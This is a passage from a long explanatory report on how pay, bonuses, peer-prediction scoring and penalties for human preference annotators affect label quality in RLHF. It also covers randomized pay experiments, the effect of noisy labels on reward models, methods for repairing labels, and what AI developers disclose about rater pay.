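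I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

For repeated items, c is 1 − δ. For expert comparisons, c is the average similarity between the expert's taste and the annotator's. When η = 0.95, a repeated item with δ = 0.1 has I ≈ 3.0, and an expert comparison with c = 0.3 has I ≈ 0.1. Under a linear bonus, the vendor would therefore need roughly 30 expert comparisons to match one repeated item.

Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to a hundredth under a linear bonus, but only to about a fourteenth under a threshold bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than a linear bonus does. These results describe the shortfall's rate of decline, not its size, so a vendor with 50 checked items can't use them to decide which bonus is better. Neither bonus was tested on annotators, but in calculations based on four preference datasets and invented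 figures for effort and pay, the shortfall also shrank faster under the linear bonus.

Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that annotators are risk-averse. If they cared only about their average pay, a linear bonus could reach the ideal with any number of checks, because good and bad luck would cancel out. The second is that annotators can adjust their care by any amount. For workers with only a few levels of effort, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Frick and colleagues (2023) that threshold bonuses are best and that their shortfall shrinks exponentially as n grows. An annotator who can only be careful or careless can't ease off slightly, and a pass mark set between the two levels is soon enough to distinguish them.

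It seems more realistic to treat attention over 1,000 comparisons as something raters can adjust by degrees. But pasting everything into a chatbot is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so a threshold may work better against outright cheating than against gradual carelessness. A threshold also gives people far below it little reason to improve slightly. In the example with 100 repeated items, going from an η of 0.80 to 0.90 raises the chance of a bonus from 16% to about 65%, but going from 0.50 to 0.60 hardly changes it.

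### How large the bonus has to be

When δ is 0.1, raising η by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.9 / 2, or 4.5 percentage points, to the share of repeated items on which an annotator's two answers match. If the vendor pays $1 per match, she can expect to earn $4.50 more per 100 repeated items for the extra care, enough to pay for 18 minutes of her time at $15 an hour.

The extra care takes far longer than that. She doesn't know which items the vendor will repeat, so she has to be more careful with all of them. Suppose she does 1,000 comparisons and, as in the earlier piece-rate example, a careful one takes 12 minutes and a hasty one takes four. Raising η by 0.1 means judging another 100 comparisons with care, which adds 800 minutes of work, worth $200. To cover that, the vendor would have to pay about $44 per match.

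At that price the vendor can't afford to pay for every match, since someone flipping coins would average 50 out of 100. It could instead offer $1,000 in base pay, enough to cover 1,000 hasty comparisons at $15 an hour, plus $44.44 for each match above 50. An annotator with an η of 0.95 would then earn about $2,900 on average, which is what her time is worth. But about two-thirds of her pay would depend on 100 items, and luck would typically move her pay by $115 in either direction.

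Many annotators would take some care even without a bonus, for instance because they want to keep the job, so a smaller bonus than the model's may be enough. A vendor should therefore set the amount by measuring how annotators respond, not by relying on the model. Using the model would also require knowing how much effort care takes each annotator and how much she dislikes risk, and no vendor knows either.

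An annotator who always picks the longer answer is a bigger problem, because she matches her own earlier choices on all 100 items. Under the scheme above, she would earn about $3,200, more than the careful annotator, for perhaps a third of the work. A vendor that pays for consistency should therefore also pay for correct answers to gold questions, including some in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

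### Paying by what colleagues say

Another approach, called peer prediction, compares an annotator's answers with other people's in a way meant to reward honesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed it for product raters, among others, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004).

In their example, good and bad products are equally common. Good ones please 85% of customers and bad ones please 45%. A customer who has a bad experience will suspect that the product is bad, but she should still put the chance that the next customer is pleased at 54%. If the site pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience. Paying for agreement therefore suppresses bad reviews, which are the ones shoppers most need.

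Miller and colleagues' rule pays a customer according to how well her report predicts another customer's. The site uses her report to calculate the probability of each report the other customer could give. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the report the other customer actually gives. If she reports a good experience, the site calculates a 71% chance that the other customer will too, so she scores ln 0.71 if the other customer does and ln 0.29 otherwise.

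| Her experience | Her report | Average pay at $1 per match | Average peer-prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | $0.46 | −0.69 |
| Bad | Good | $0.54 | −0.75 |
| Good | Good | $0.71 | −0.60 |
| Good | Bad | $0.29 | −0.66 |

Under the peer-prediction score, honesty pays better after either experience. The site can add $2 to every score so that nobody owes money, and can multiply the scores if a difference of six cents is too small to notice. The customer has to trust the formula but doesn't have to calculate anything.

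She also has to expect other people to be honest. If everyone always reports a good experience, each person scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, while honest customers average −0.63. So a group that ignores the product earns more than an honest group, and nobody in it gains by being the only one to switch to honest reports.

Later rules deal with this by also comparing answers to different questions. One of them, correlated agreement, adds a point when two annotators give the same answer to the same question and subtracts one when their answers to different questions match. If every annotator always clicks the left-hand answer, their answers always match in both cases, so they score zero.

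Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapt the idea to pairwise comparisons, with RLHF as one of the intended uses. Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B. The vendor finds one colleague who compared a third answer, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. If A really is better than B, then C should beat B more often than it beats A. An annotator who says A is better gets

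2 × (1 if the first colleague chose C, otherwise 0) − 2 × (1 if the second colleague chose C, otherwise 0)

and one who says B is better gets the same amount with the sign reversed. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 1.5 in the Bradley-Terry model, C beats B 62% of the time and A 38% of the time. Choosing A then earns 0.49 on average and choosing B loses 0.49. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is the best reply to honest colleagues, and that no other strategy shared by everyone pays more. They then checked the rule on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, where it still favoured truthful reports, but they did not pay anyone by it.

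The proof assumes that an annotator knows nothing about the two answers beyond her own impression of which is better. Real annotators know more, so someone who prefers the short answer but expects most people to prefer the long one will earn more by choosing the long one.

Annotators can also agree for bad reasons without talking to each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that peer prediction works poorly whenever raters can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as the length of a chatbot's answer. If everyone picks the longer answer, they match on every pair, and when the software shuffles left and right, their answers to different pairs match only half the time. Correlated agreement subtracts the second rate from the first, so it would give them 0.5 points per pair. Honest annotators judging pairs that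 split people 73 to 27 would match on 61% of them and score only about 0.11.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme, in which a trusted evaluator checks a random share of each rater's work. The rater's reward for the checked work depends on her agreement with the evaluator, and she receives the reward for the rest unconditionally. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction rules while using fewer trusted checks. Their main example is students grading one another, with teaching assistants as the trusted evaluators. A laboratory has no such authority on matters of taste, but it does on gold questions and can apply the rule there.

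The Bayesian truth serum, proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), is meant for questions of taste. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted are rewarded. If annotators predict on average that 20% will choose B and 27% do, B earns a positive score, ln(0.27/0.20), or 0.30, and A a slightly negative one. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so an annotator who prefers B should expect the group to underestimate B's support. In Prelec's model, she therefore maximizes her expected score by answering honestly, even if she knows she is in the minority.

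The drawback is extra work, since each label needs a prediction as well as a choice. The three to five verdicts per pair that NVIDIA collected would give only a rough estimate of B's real support.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that peer-prediction rules can also fail when a vendor converts the scores into a threshold bonus. Most of these rules make honesty the best strategy on average, but a dishonest strategy can still be more likely to produce a high score. For example, a rule that pays more for matching on rare answers might pay $5 for a match on B, which makes up 20% of labels, and $1.25 for a match on A. If two honest annotators both choose B on 10% of pairs and both choose A on 70%, each earns an average of $1.38 per pair. If one of them instead always chose B, that annotator would average only $1.00 but would double the chance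 of a $5 match from 10% to 20%. Always choosing B is therefore the better strategy for anyone who needs a $5 score to win a prize.

One remedy is a lottery in which a higher score gives an annotator a better chance of winning a fixed bonus. This restores the incentive to be honest but makes everyone's pay depend partly on luck. For tasks with two possible answers, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose fixing in advance how often each answer should occur. If an annotator chooses A too often, the software flips some of those choices at random before it counts matches. This removes the gain from overusing the popular answer, though annotators might reasonably object to having their answers changed.

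There is little evidence that any of this works on people. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 financial and social incentives on a content analysis task on Mechanical Turk. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the Bayesian truth serum and a punishment for disagreeing with other workers clearly did best. Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

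Both leading schemes made workers think about what their peers would say. Probably few workers followed the mathematics of the truth serum, so thinking about peers may have helped more than the formula did. The study measured accuracy, and thinking about other people's answers may well make a worker more accurate on a question with a correct answer. On a question of taste, though, it could pull her towards the majority.

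AI researchers have also applied peer prediction to models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction as part of RLHF design. It also notes a trade-off in related work on preference reports, where rules that leave annotators less to gain from misreporting can produce a worse final model.

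### Bonuses that people have actually worked for

The best experiments on quality bonuses come from Ho and colleagues, who hired workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. Each earned $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes other workers found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus. Giving everyone the extra $1 unconditionally had the same effect, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

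An unconditional raise improved the work, although Mason and Watts found that higher pay didn't. Ho and colleagues argue that the raise helped because workers on Mechanical Turk always fear rejection and try harder when they have more money to lose. To test this, the researchers guaranteed some workers their base pay for finding a single mistake. When there was no quality bonus, these workers found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who had no guarantee.

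In another experiment, one group could earn a bonus by finding five mistakes, and another by finding 25% of the mistakes other workers found, which was also about five. The group that knew the exact number found 1.9 fewer mistakes, as one would expect if people do just enough to pass. But they didn't stop reading any earlier than the other group, so the difference may have another cause. Requiring workers to find 100% gave no clear improvement over offering no bonus, perhaps because some of them gave up.

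A five-cent bonus on top of $0.50 had no noticeable effect, and each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found no difference between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents. But the study had no group without a bonus, and base pay was only one cent per task, so even the smallest bonus was large by comparison.

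Changing the bonus partway through did affect performance. Workers looked for five differences between two pictures, then did the same with a second pair. Compared with workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents, those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 differences, and those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents got worse by 0.62. A vendor that starts a project with a high bonus and then cuts it may get worse work than if it had started low.

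Bonuses also failed on some tasks. Workers who transcribed handwriting were already 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed speech with strong accents were only 75% accurate, but a bonus didn't help them either, apparently because they couldn't make out the words however hard they listened. Workers who took longer did better at proofreading and at spotting differences between images, where bonuses worked, but not at either kind of transcription.

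Ho and colleagues therefore suggest a pilot with flat pay, to see whether people who spend more time produce better work. A laboratory could run a similar pilot for preference labels, using gold questions to measure quality. Bonuses seem more likely to help with comparisons that depend on facts an annotator can look up than with a choice between two poems.

Research on reviews has found something similar. In *When Paying for Reviews Pays Off*, Yu, Khern-am-nuai and Pinsonneault (2022) studied a large Asian restaurant site that rewarded people according to the quality of their reviews. After receiving a reward, people wrote more and better reviews, and their reviews did not become significantly more favourable. Best Buy's flat reward, by contrast, had brought in shorter and simpler reviews. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of paying for quality, and the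 restaurant site didn't assign rewards at random.

Wang, Ghose and Ipeirotis (2012) ran a randomized experiment on Mechanical Turk in *Bonus, Disclosure, and Choice*. Payment alone didn't change the quality of reviews, but a bonus for good work improved it, as did requiring reviewers to disclose the payment. Restricting which products people could review made the reviews worse. That last result is a concern for annotation projects, because annotators usually have to take the next item in the queue. Letting them choose broad subjects, then assigning pairs at random within those subjects, might recover some of the benefit of choice without letting them avoid hard pairs.

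All of these tasks had correct answers or produced text that someone could grade. The closest test with preference labels is Liu, Cai and colleagues' Prolific study, but everyone in it could earn the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Nobody seems to have compared threshold and linear bonuses for people choosing between chatbot answers.

### Rejected work, dismissal and appeals

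A vendor can also punish bad results by refusing to pay, suspending the annotator or ending her contract. On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejects a piece of work pays nothing for it, and the worker's approval rating falls. Clients can see that rating, so one rejection can also keep her from getting other jobs.

Penalties work to some extent. The fear of rejection improved proofreading, and Ho and colleagues report that, of the four quality-based payments Shaw and colleagues tested, only punishing disagreement produced results significantly different from ordinary pay. The bonuses and penalties in that study were only three cents, though. Most laboratories should avoid penalizing disagreement when collecting preference labels, because it encourages annotators to hide unusual opinions.

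The other difficulty is that careful annotators get penalized too. The test described earlier, with 137 repeated items, fails 20% of annotators with an η of 0.95 and 95% of those with an η of 0.80. If a vendor has 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, about 18 careful annotators and nine or ten careless ones will fail, so about two out of three people who fail are careful. If the vendor runs the test every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, it will lose 59% of its careful annotators within a month.

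If the vendor ran a second test on fresh items, only about four of the 90 careful annotators would fail both times, compared with nine of the 10 careless ones. The vendor could reasonably withhold a small bonus after one failure, since bad luck would then cost an annotator little, and wait for two failures and some other evidence before ending a contract. Even then, about three in ten of the people it dismissed would be careful, so dismissed annotators need a way to object.

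An appeal should take much less than the three months that the suspended Outlier worker waited. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear it, and the annotator should see at least a few of the items she failed, with both of her choices. She may have looked up a fact between the two showings, or thought the two responses equally good and had no button to say so. The vendor would have to retire the items it showed her, but that is a small loss. If she wins, the vendor should pay her for the time she lost, because otherwise a wrongful suspension costs it nothing.

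The vendor should also track how appeals turn out. A high success rate would suggest that its pass mark is too strict or its gold answers are wrong. A low rate is weaker evidence that they are sound, since people who need the work may be afraid to complain.

Vendors may not need to threaten to withhold pay. When Ho and colleagues offered a bonus for quality, guaranteeing the base pay made no significant difference to how many mistakes workers found. This is one result from a proofreading task, and a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed. But it suggests that a vendor can promise to pay for every completed task, tie only the bonus to the checks, and still get careful work.

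## Testing collected labels for effects of pay

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varied pay for people comparing chatbot answers. The Prolific study by Liu, Cai and colleagues comes closest, but it offered everyone the same pay. A laboratory that wants to know whether its pay scheme changed its labels therefore has to run its own experiment. It can do this as part of an ordinary labeling project, since it would have bought most of the labels anyway.

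### Assigning pay at random

Suppose the laboratory wants to compare paying $15 an hour with paying $3 per comparison. A careful annotator who takes 12 minutes per comparison earns the same either way, so the test is about how the vendor calculates pay, not how much it pays. Both groups of annotators should get the same instructions, software and checks, just as Airbnb sent both groups of guests a reminder but offered only one group a coupon. If the instructions change during the test, they should change for everyone on the same day.

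The vendor should assign individuals at random, not whole teams. Teammates share a manager, a schedule and perhaps an idea of what the client wants, so their labels may be similar regardless of pay. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) estimates that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured this correlation for preference labels.

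The timing of the pay announcement matters too, because a higher advertised rate may attract different people. Ho and colleagues addressed this in a picture-comparison experiment. They paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents to agree to hear about future tasks. They then randomly assigned 800 of these workers to four pay schemes and showed each person only their own version of the task. One group saw an offer of $1.50. Another accepted the task for $0.50 and then learned of an extra $1. These two groups did about equally well, and both did better than workers who got only $0.50. If the advertised $1.50 had attracted better workers, the group that saw it in advance should have done better than the group that got the surprise, unless the surprise helped just as much. A laboratory could copy these three groups to test whether higher pay attracts different annotators or changes their effort,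 though a rate for weeks of work may attract people in a way that a rate for nine minutes doesn't.

Both groups should judge pairs from the same pool, with software choosing which pairs each person sees and shuffling the order. It also helps if everyone judges a first batch at the same hourly rate before learning their pay scheme, so that the laboratory can compare each annotator's later labels with her earlier ones. Annotators who discover that colleagues earn more for the same work may become discouraged, so the vendor should keep the test short and make up any shortfall in pay afterwards.

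### Choosing what to measure

| Outcome | What a difference between the groups may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | One group is reading less, or stretching the work | People leaving a page open while they do something else |
| Share choosing the first-listed answer | Clicking without reading, if the share is far from 50% | Better answers in one position, if the order isn't random |
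| Share choosing the longer answer | Judging by appearance | Careful readers noticing useful detail |
| Share of ties | Avoiding a decision | Careful readers finding the answers equally good |
| Average score for single answers | Leniency or strictness | Different people staying to the end |
| Agreement with one's own earlier label | More or less care | Memory, or a fixed habit such as picking the longer answer |
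| Change from the start to the end of a session | Tiredness | Harder items coming later, if the order isn't random |

NVIDIA's data show why the order of the answers has to be random. Annotators tended to prefer the second answer, but it may have been better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that the second answer also got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first.

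If the laboratory tests seven independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. Before collecting any labels, it should therefore name one main outcome and decide what to adjust for. It should treat the other outcomes as evidence about the cause.

Time spent per label is a sensitive sign that pay has changed how people work, but a poor measure of how much better the labels are. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Some, chosen at random, could earn £3 on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were right. They spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds instead of 2.47), but were only about two percentage points more accurate (80.1% against 78.2%).

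The bonus's estimated effect on accuracy shrank by about half and lost statistical significance when Laux and colleagues adjusted for how hard and how clear people had found the task. But people reported this after doing the task, so the bonus could have changed their answers, and the adjustment may have hidden part of its effect. Instructions affected accuracy far more than the bonus did, with detailed rules producing 85.6% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a one-sentence standard.

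As an extra outcome, written explanations are weak evidence that a label reflects a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. Their justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

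If none of the outcomes differ with pay, pay may not matter, or the annotators may be handing the work to chatbots. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models a set of tasks with and without a promise of money, and their average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6%. The paper suggests using responsiveness to incentives to tell people from machines. But a lack of response is at best a hint that annotators used chatbots, because people often ignore small incentives too.

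### When annotators leave

Suppose 100 annotators start in each group. Half are strict and give single answers an average of 3.4 out of 5, and the other half are generous and give 4.0, so the average is 3.7. Under the piece rate, 20 of the strict annotators quit, perhaps because they read slowly and earn less than they had hoped. The remaining 80 average

(30 × 3.4 + 50 × 4.0) / 80 = 3.775

The average has risen by 0.075 although nobody has become more lenient. It would have risen by the same amount if all 100 had stayed and each had become 0.075 more lenient. The laboratory can't tell from the average alone which of these happened.

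Comparing the 80 who stayed with their own scores on the first batch can help. They would have averaged 3.775 on that batch too, so the comparison shows no change. But nobody can observe how the 20 who left would have rated under the piece rate, and it might have affected them most.

Even a few departures can put a small effect in doubt. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time under hourly pay, where everyone stays, and 63% under the piece rate, where 5% leave. On the extreme assumption that those who left would always have chosen the shorter answer, the figure for the whole piece-rate group is 59.9% and the effect disappears. If they would have chosen the longer answer half the time, the figure is 62.4% and most of the effect remains. A laboratory should report both calculations, and it can narrow the range by paying people who leave to come back for one short final batch.

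Ho and colleagues checked that similar numbers of workers finished under each scheme. This check is useful, but it would miss strict people leaving one group while an equal number of generous people left the other. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), an experiment in which crowd workers marked cells in images, the dropout rate was 4% higher in the group with the least reason to think its work mattered. The researchers presumed that those who left would have done much worse work, so their leaving would make that group look better than it should. Laux and colleagues report only on the 307 people who finished, so their results don't show whether the bonus also affected who finished.

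### How many labels the test needs

To detect a rise from 60% to 63% in the share of longer answers chosen, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the laboratory needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37] / 0.03²

or about 4,130 labels in each group. The formula treats every label as independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice one annotator supplies many labels, and someone who likes detail will choose longer answers again and again.

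Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. A ρ of 0.05 means individual annotators' rates of choosing the longer answer typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. With 50 labels per annotator, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 14,200 labels from 285 annotators.

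Getting more labels from the same people hardly helps. With 500 labels each, the laboratory would still need about 214 annotators per group, who would have to produce 107,000 labels. With ten labels each, about 6,000 labels would be enough, but the laboratory would need 600 annotators per group. These figures assume that ρ is 0.05, which is only a guess. If ρ were 0.10, the laboratory would need nearly 490 annotators per group at 50 labels each, instead of 285. It can estimate ρ from the first batch before it decides how many people to recruit.

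At $3 a label, the two groups of 285 would cost about $85,000. Most of that would be spent anyway, because the labels can be used for training like any others. If the pool has 2,850 pairs, each pair gets about five labels from each group.

A test of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the test shows no difference, the laboratory can rule out a large effect of pay on how often raters choose longer answers, but not an effect of one point. Detecting a one-point effect would take about nine times as many labels.

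### What careless labels do to a model

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much wrong labels harm a model trained on them. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human opinion and deliberately made between 5% and 50% of the labels disagree with it. They then trained a small language model on these labels and measured its win rate, or how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. Up to 30% wrong labels, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong but made it worse at 50%.

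A commitment level of η corresponds to reversing (1 − η)/2 of the verdicts at random. In the earlier piece-rate example, the average label had an η of 0.45, which corresponds to reversing 27.5% of verdicts. That alone would do moderate harm. But Gao, Alon and Metzler cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are already wrong when judged against a reference such as expert judgment. If 20% are wrong, reversing 27.5% of all verdicts at random raises the total to 36.5%, closer to the range where each further error does much more harm. Some of that 20% is presumably honest disagreement.

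Reward models also seem to tolerate a lot of random noise. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced some of NVIDIA's labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, and to 75.7% with half replaced. The first drop may be partly chance, because accuracy can vary by several points for no obvious reason. When they instead moved labels one step up or down the scale, accuracy was 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved.

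Bad labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a public dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used simulated annotators, found that label noise was the most important cause of a similar problem called over-optimization, in which a chatbot's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving.

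Wu's reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels reversed. So a reward model can learn to favour long answers even if annotators don't. To find out whether pay made annotators favour long answers, a laboratory has to examine the labels rather than the model trained on them.

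### When the errors lean one way

Errors that lean one way don't average out as random errors do, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a simple formula for their effect. If a fraction f of labels come from people whose chance of choosing a certain kind of answer has shifted by δ, the overall share of labels favouring that kind of answer shifts by f × δ, however many labels the laboratory buys. They wrote about annotators under emotional strain, but the formula applies equally to pay. If a pay scheme makes a fifth of the labels 15 percentage points more likely to favour the longer answer, the share favouring it rises by three points, for example from 60% to 63%.

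In the Bradley-Terry model, that raises the longer answer's advantage from ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405, to ln(0.63/0.37), or 0.532. Training can magnify this small increase of 0.127. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its starting version. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the increase multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.127/λ) in an ideal training run. With a λ of 1, the odds rise by 14%, and with a λ of 0.1, they become 3.6 times as high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on how much this happens in practice.

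The noise experiments don't settle the question either. The errors that Gao, Alon and Metzler added to the labels favoured no particular kind of answer. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one step and call this noise systematic, but each label was as likely to move up as down.

In another of Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins changed which answer the smaller reward model scored higher in 40% of cases, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins changed it in only 23%. Annotators who lean towards longer answers tend to reverse close calls in which the shorter answer is slightly better, whereas careless annotators get half of the close calls right by guessing. The result is therefore a better guide to the harm from a shared bias than to the harm from carelessness, though Wu didn't choose the reversed pairs by length.

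### Repairing the labels

If the test shows that a pay scheme made the labels worse, the laboratory can stop using the scheme, but it still has to decide what to do with the labels it has already bought.

One remedy is to give less weight to annotators who were careless or supplied too much of the data. In the piece-rate example, counting each annotator equally, instead of each label, raises the average η from 0.45 to 0.6. The uneven label weights waste some data, but overall the labels become worth about a third more. This remedy requires knowing who produced each label, and it doesn't correct a bias that all the annotators share.

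A developer that knows how often labels are wrong can also correct for it in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that does this. The idea is easiest to see with a single pair. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random and a share q of the recorded labels favours answer A, then the share of people who really prefer A is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

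Coin flips on 20% of items reverse 10% of labels, so ε is 0.1. In the earlier example, this lowered A's share from 73% to 68.4%, and the formula restores it to 73%. When ε is 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) likewise assumes an error rate below one half.

The answer depends heavily on the error rate ε, which nobody knows exactly. The guide suggests that most real datasets have error rates of 5% to 20%. Over that range, the same 68.4% could mean that anywhere from 70% to 81% of people prefer A. And if the errors favor one kind of answer, the correction makes the estimate worse. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer the longer answer and a pay scheme has raised the recorded share to 63%. Correcting for a random error rate of 10% would raise it further, to 66%.

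Relabelling avoids having to guess the error rate. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the human labels that a model flagged as wrong, which made up 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Chatbots trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. But a model trained on biased labels will learn the bias and may flag honest labels that conflict with it. A laboratory that suspects its pay scheme has biased its labels would do better to have new annotators, paid differently, judge a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the old labels. If it can afford to relabel more, it should start with the most closely matched pairs, where Wu found that errors do the most damage.

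Gao, Alon and Metzler tried dropping doubtful pairs. This helped with some kinds of noise, but it also throws away close calls. Keeping the chatbot closer to its starting version generally didn't help.

The remaining option is to model the bias itself. A developer can add a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the difference in length between the two answers, estimate it separately for each annotator or pay scheme, and leave it out when calculating rewards. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a related method, which estimates each label's chance of being wrong from features such as length. Chatbots trained this way lost little quality as errors increased, while those trained with ordinary direct preference optimization got worse quickly. However, the researchers had added the errors themselves, so they could check their estimates against the correct labels. In real data, a vote for the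 longer answer looks the same whether the annotator valued the extra detail or never read it.

Randomized pay solves part of this problem. If the piece-rate group favours longer answers by 0.127 more than the hourly group does on the same pairs, and annotator departures can't explain the gap, the developer can subtract 0.127 from the longer answer's advantage in the piece-rate labels. The two sets of labels then match on length, but the hourly annotators may have a bias of their own. The developer still needs padded pairs to estimate that bias.

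## What laboratories and data vendors disclose about rater pay

A laboratory can test its own labels for effects of pay because it has both the labels and the pay records. People outside the company, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot or a researcher comparing several, have to rely on what it publishes. To judge whether pay could have distorted the labels, they would need eight facts:

1. Who recruited and paid the annotators, and whose model they were judging.
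2. Whether annotators earned an hourly wage or a piece rate, how much it was, and which hours went unpaid.
3. Any quotas or time limits.
4. The rules for awarding bonuses and rejecting work.
5. The kinds of checks in use, such as gold questions or repeated items.
6. How often annotators agreed, before anyone discarded labels.
7. How the vendor chose its annotators, and how many left early.
8. Whether annotators could use AI tools.

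One of these facts can change the meaning of another. For instance, an hourly wage works like a piece rate on long tasks if the vendor caps the paid time per task. Agreement of 85% is much less encouraging if annotators earned a bonus for matching one another than if they worked independently.

### Flagship models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what developers publish. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, each for its main model in mid-2025. Seven companies supplied their own answers, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six.

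Three of the questions concern people who make new training data. A company gets one point for naming its largest sources of such data and another for publishing the instructions it gives them. To get the third, it must disclose what the workers earn, where most of them live and how it protects them. A company could do this without much effort, since the researchers' sample answer, written for an invented company, is two sentences long.

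OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned none of the three points. The table compares the eight facts with these companies' answers about how they acquired training data and with Mercor's guide to paying annotators. "Partly disclosed" means the company made a general statement without giving details for a particular model or project.

| Fact | OpenAI o3 (December 2025) | Anthropic Claude 4 (December 2025) | Google Gemini 2.5 (December 2025) | Mercor's guide (undated) |
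|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Not found | Partly disclosed | Not found | Partly disclosed |
| Pay unit and rate | Not found | Not found | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed |
| Quotas and time limits | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly disclosed |
| Bonus and rejection rules | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly disclosed |
| Checks | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly disclosed |
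| Agreement achieved | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Selection of annotators | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly disclosed |
| Use of AI tools | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The dates come from the index. All three models are now several releases old, so the table covers 2025 and not every document published since.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists the answer to all three questions as "Not disclosed". OpenAI's system card for o3, which covers the model's training and safety, mentions data from "human trainers" but not who employs them.

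Anthropic disclosed more. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it confirmed that it uses its own teams and several outside vendors, whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, but it wouldn't name the vendors. Anthropic also promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair compensation, but gives no figure. Its standard contract requires vendors of crowd work to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing and to "consider" some further good practices. Anthropic got no credit for any of this because pay, location and protections are scored as one question.

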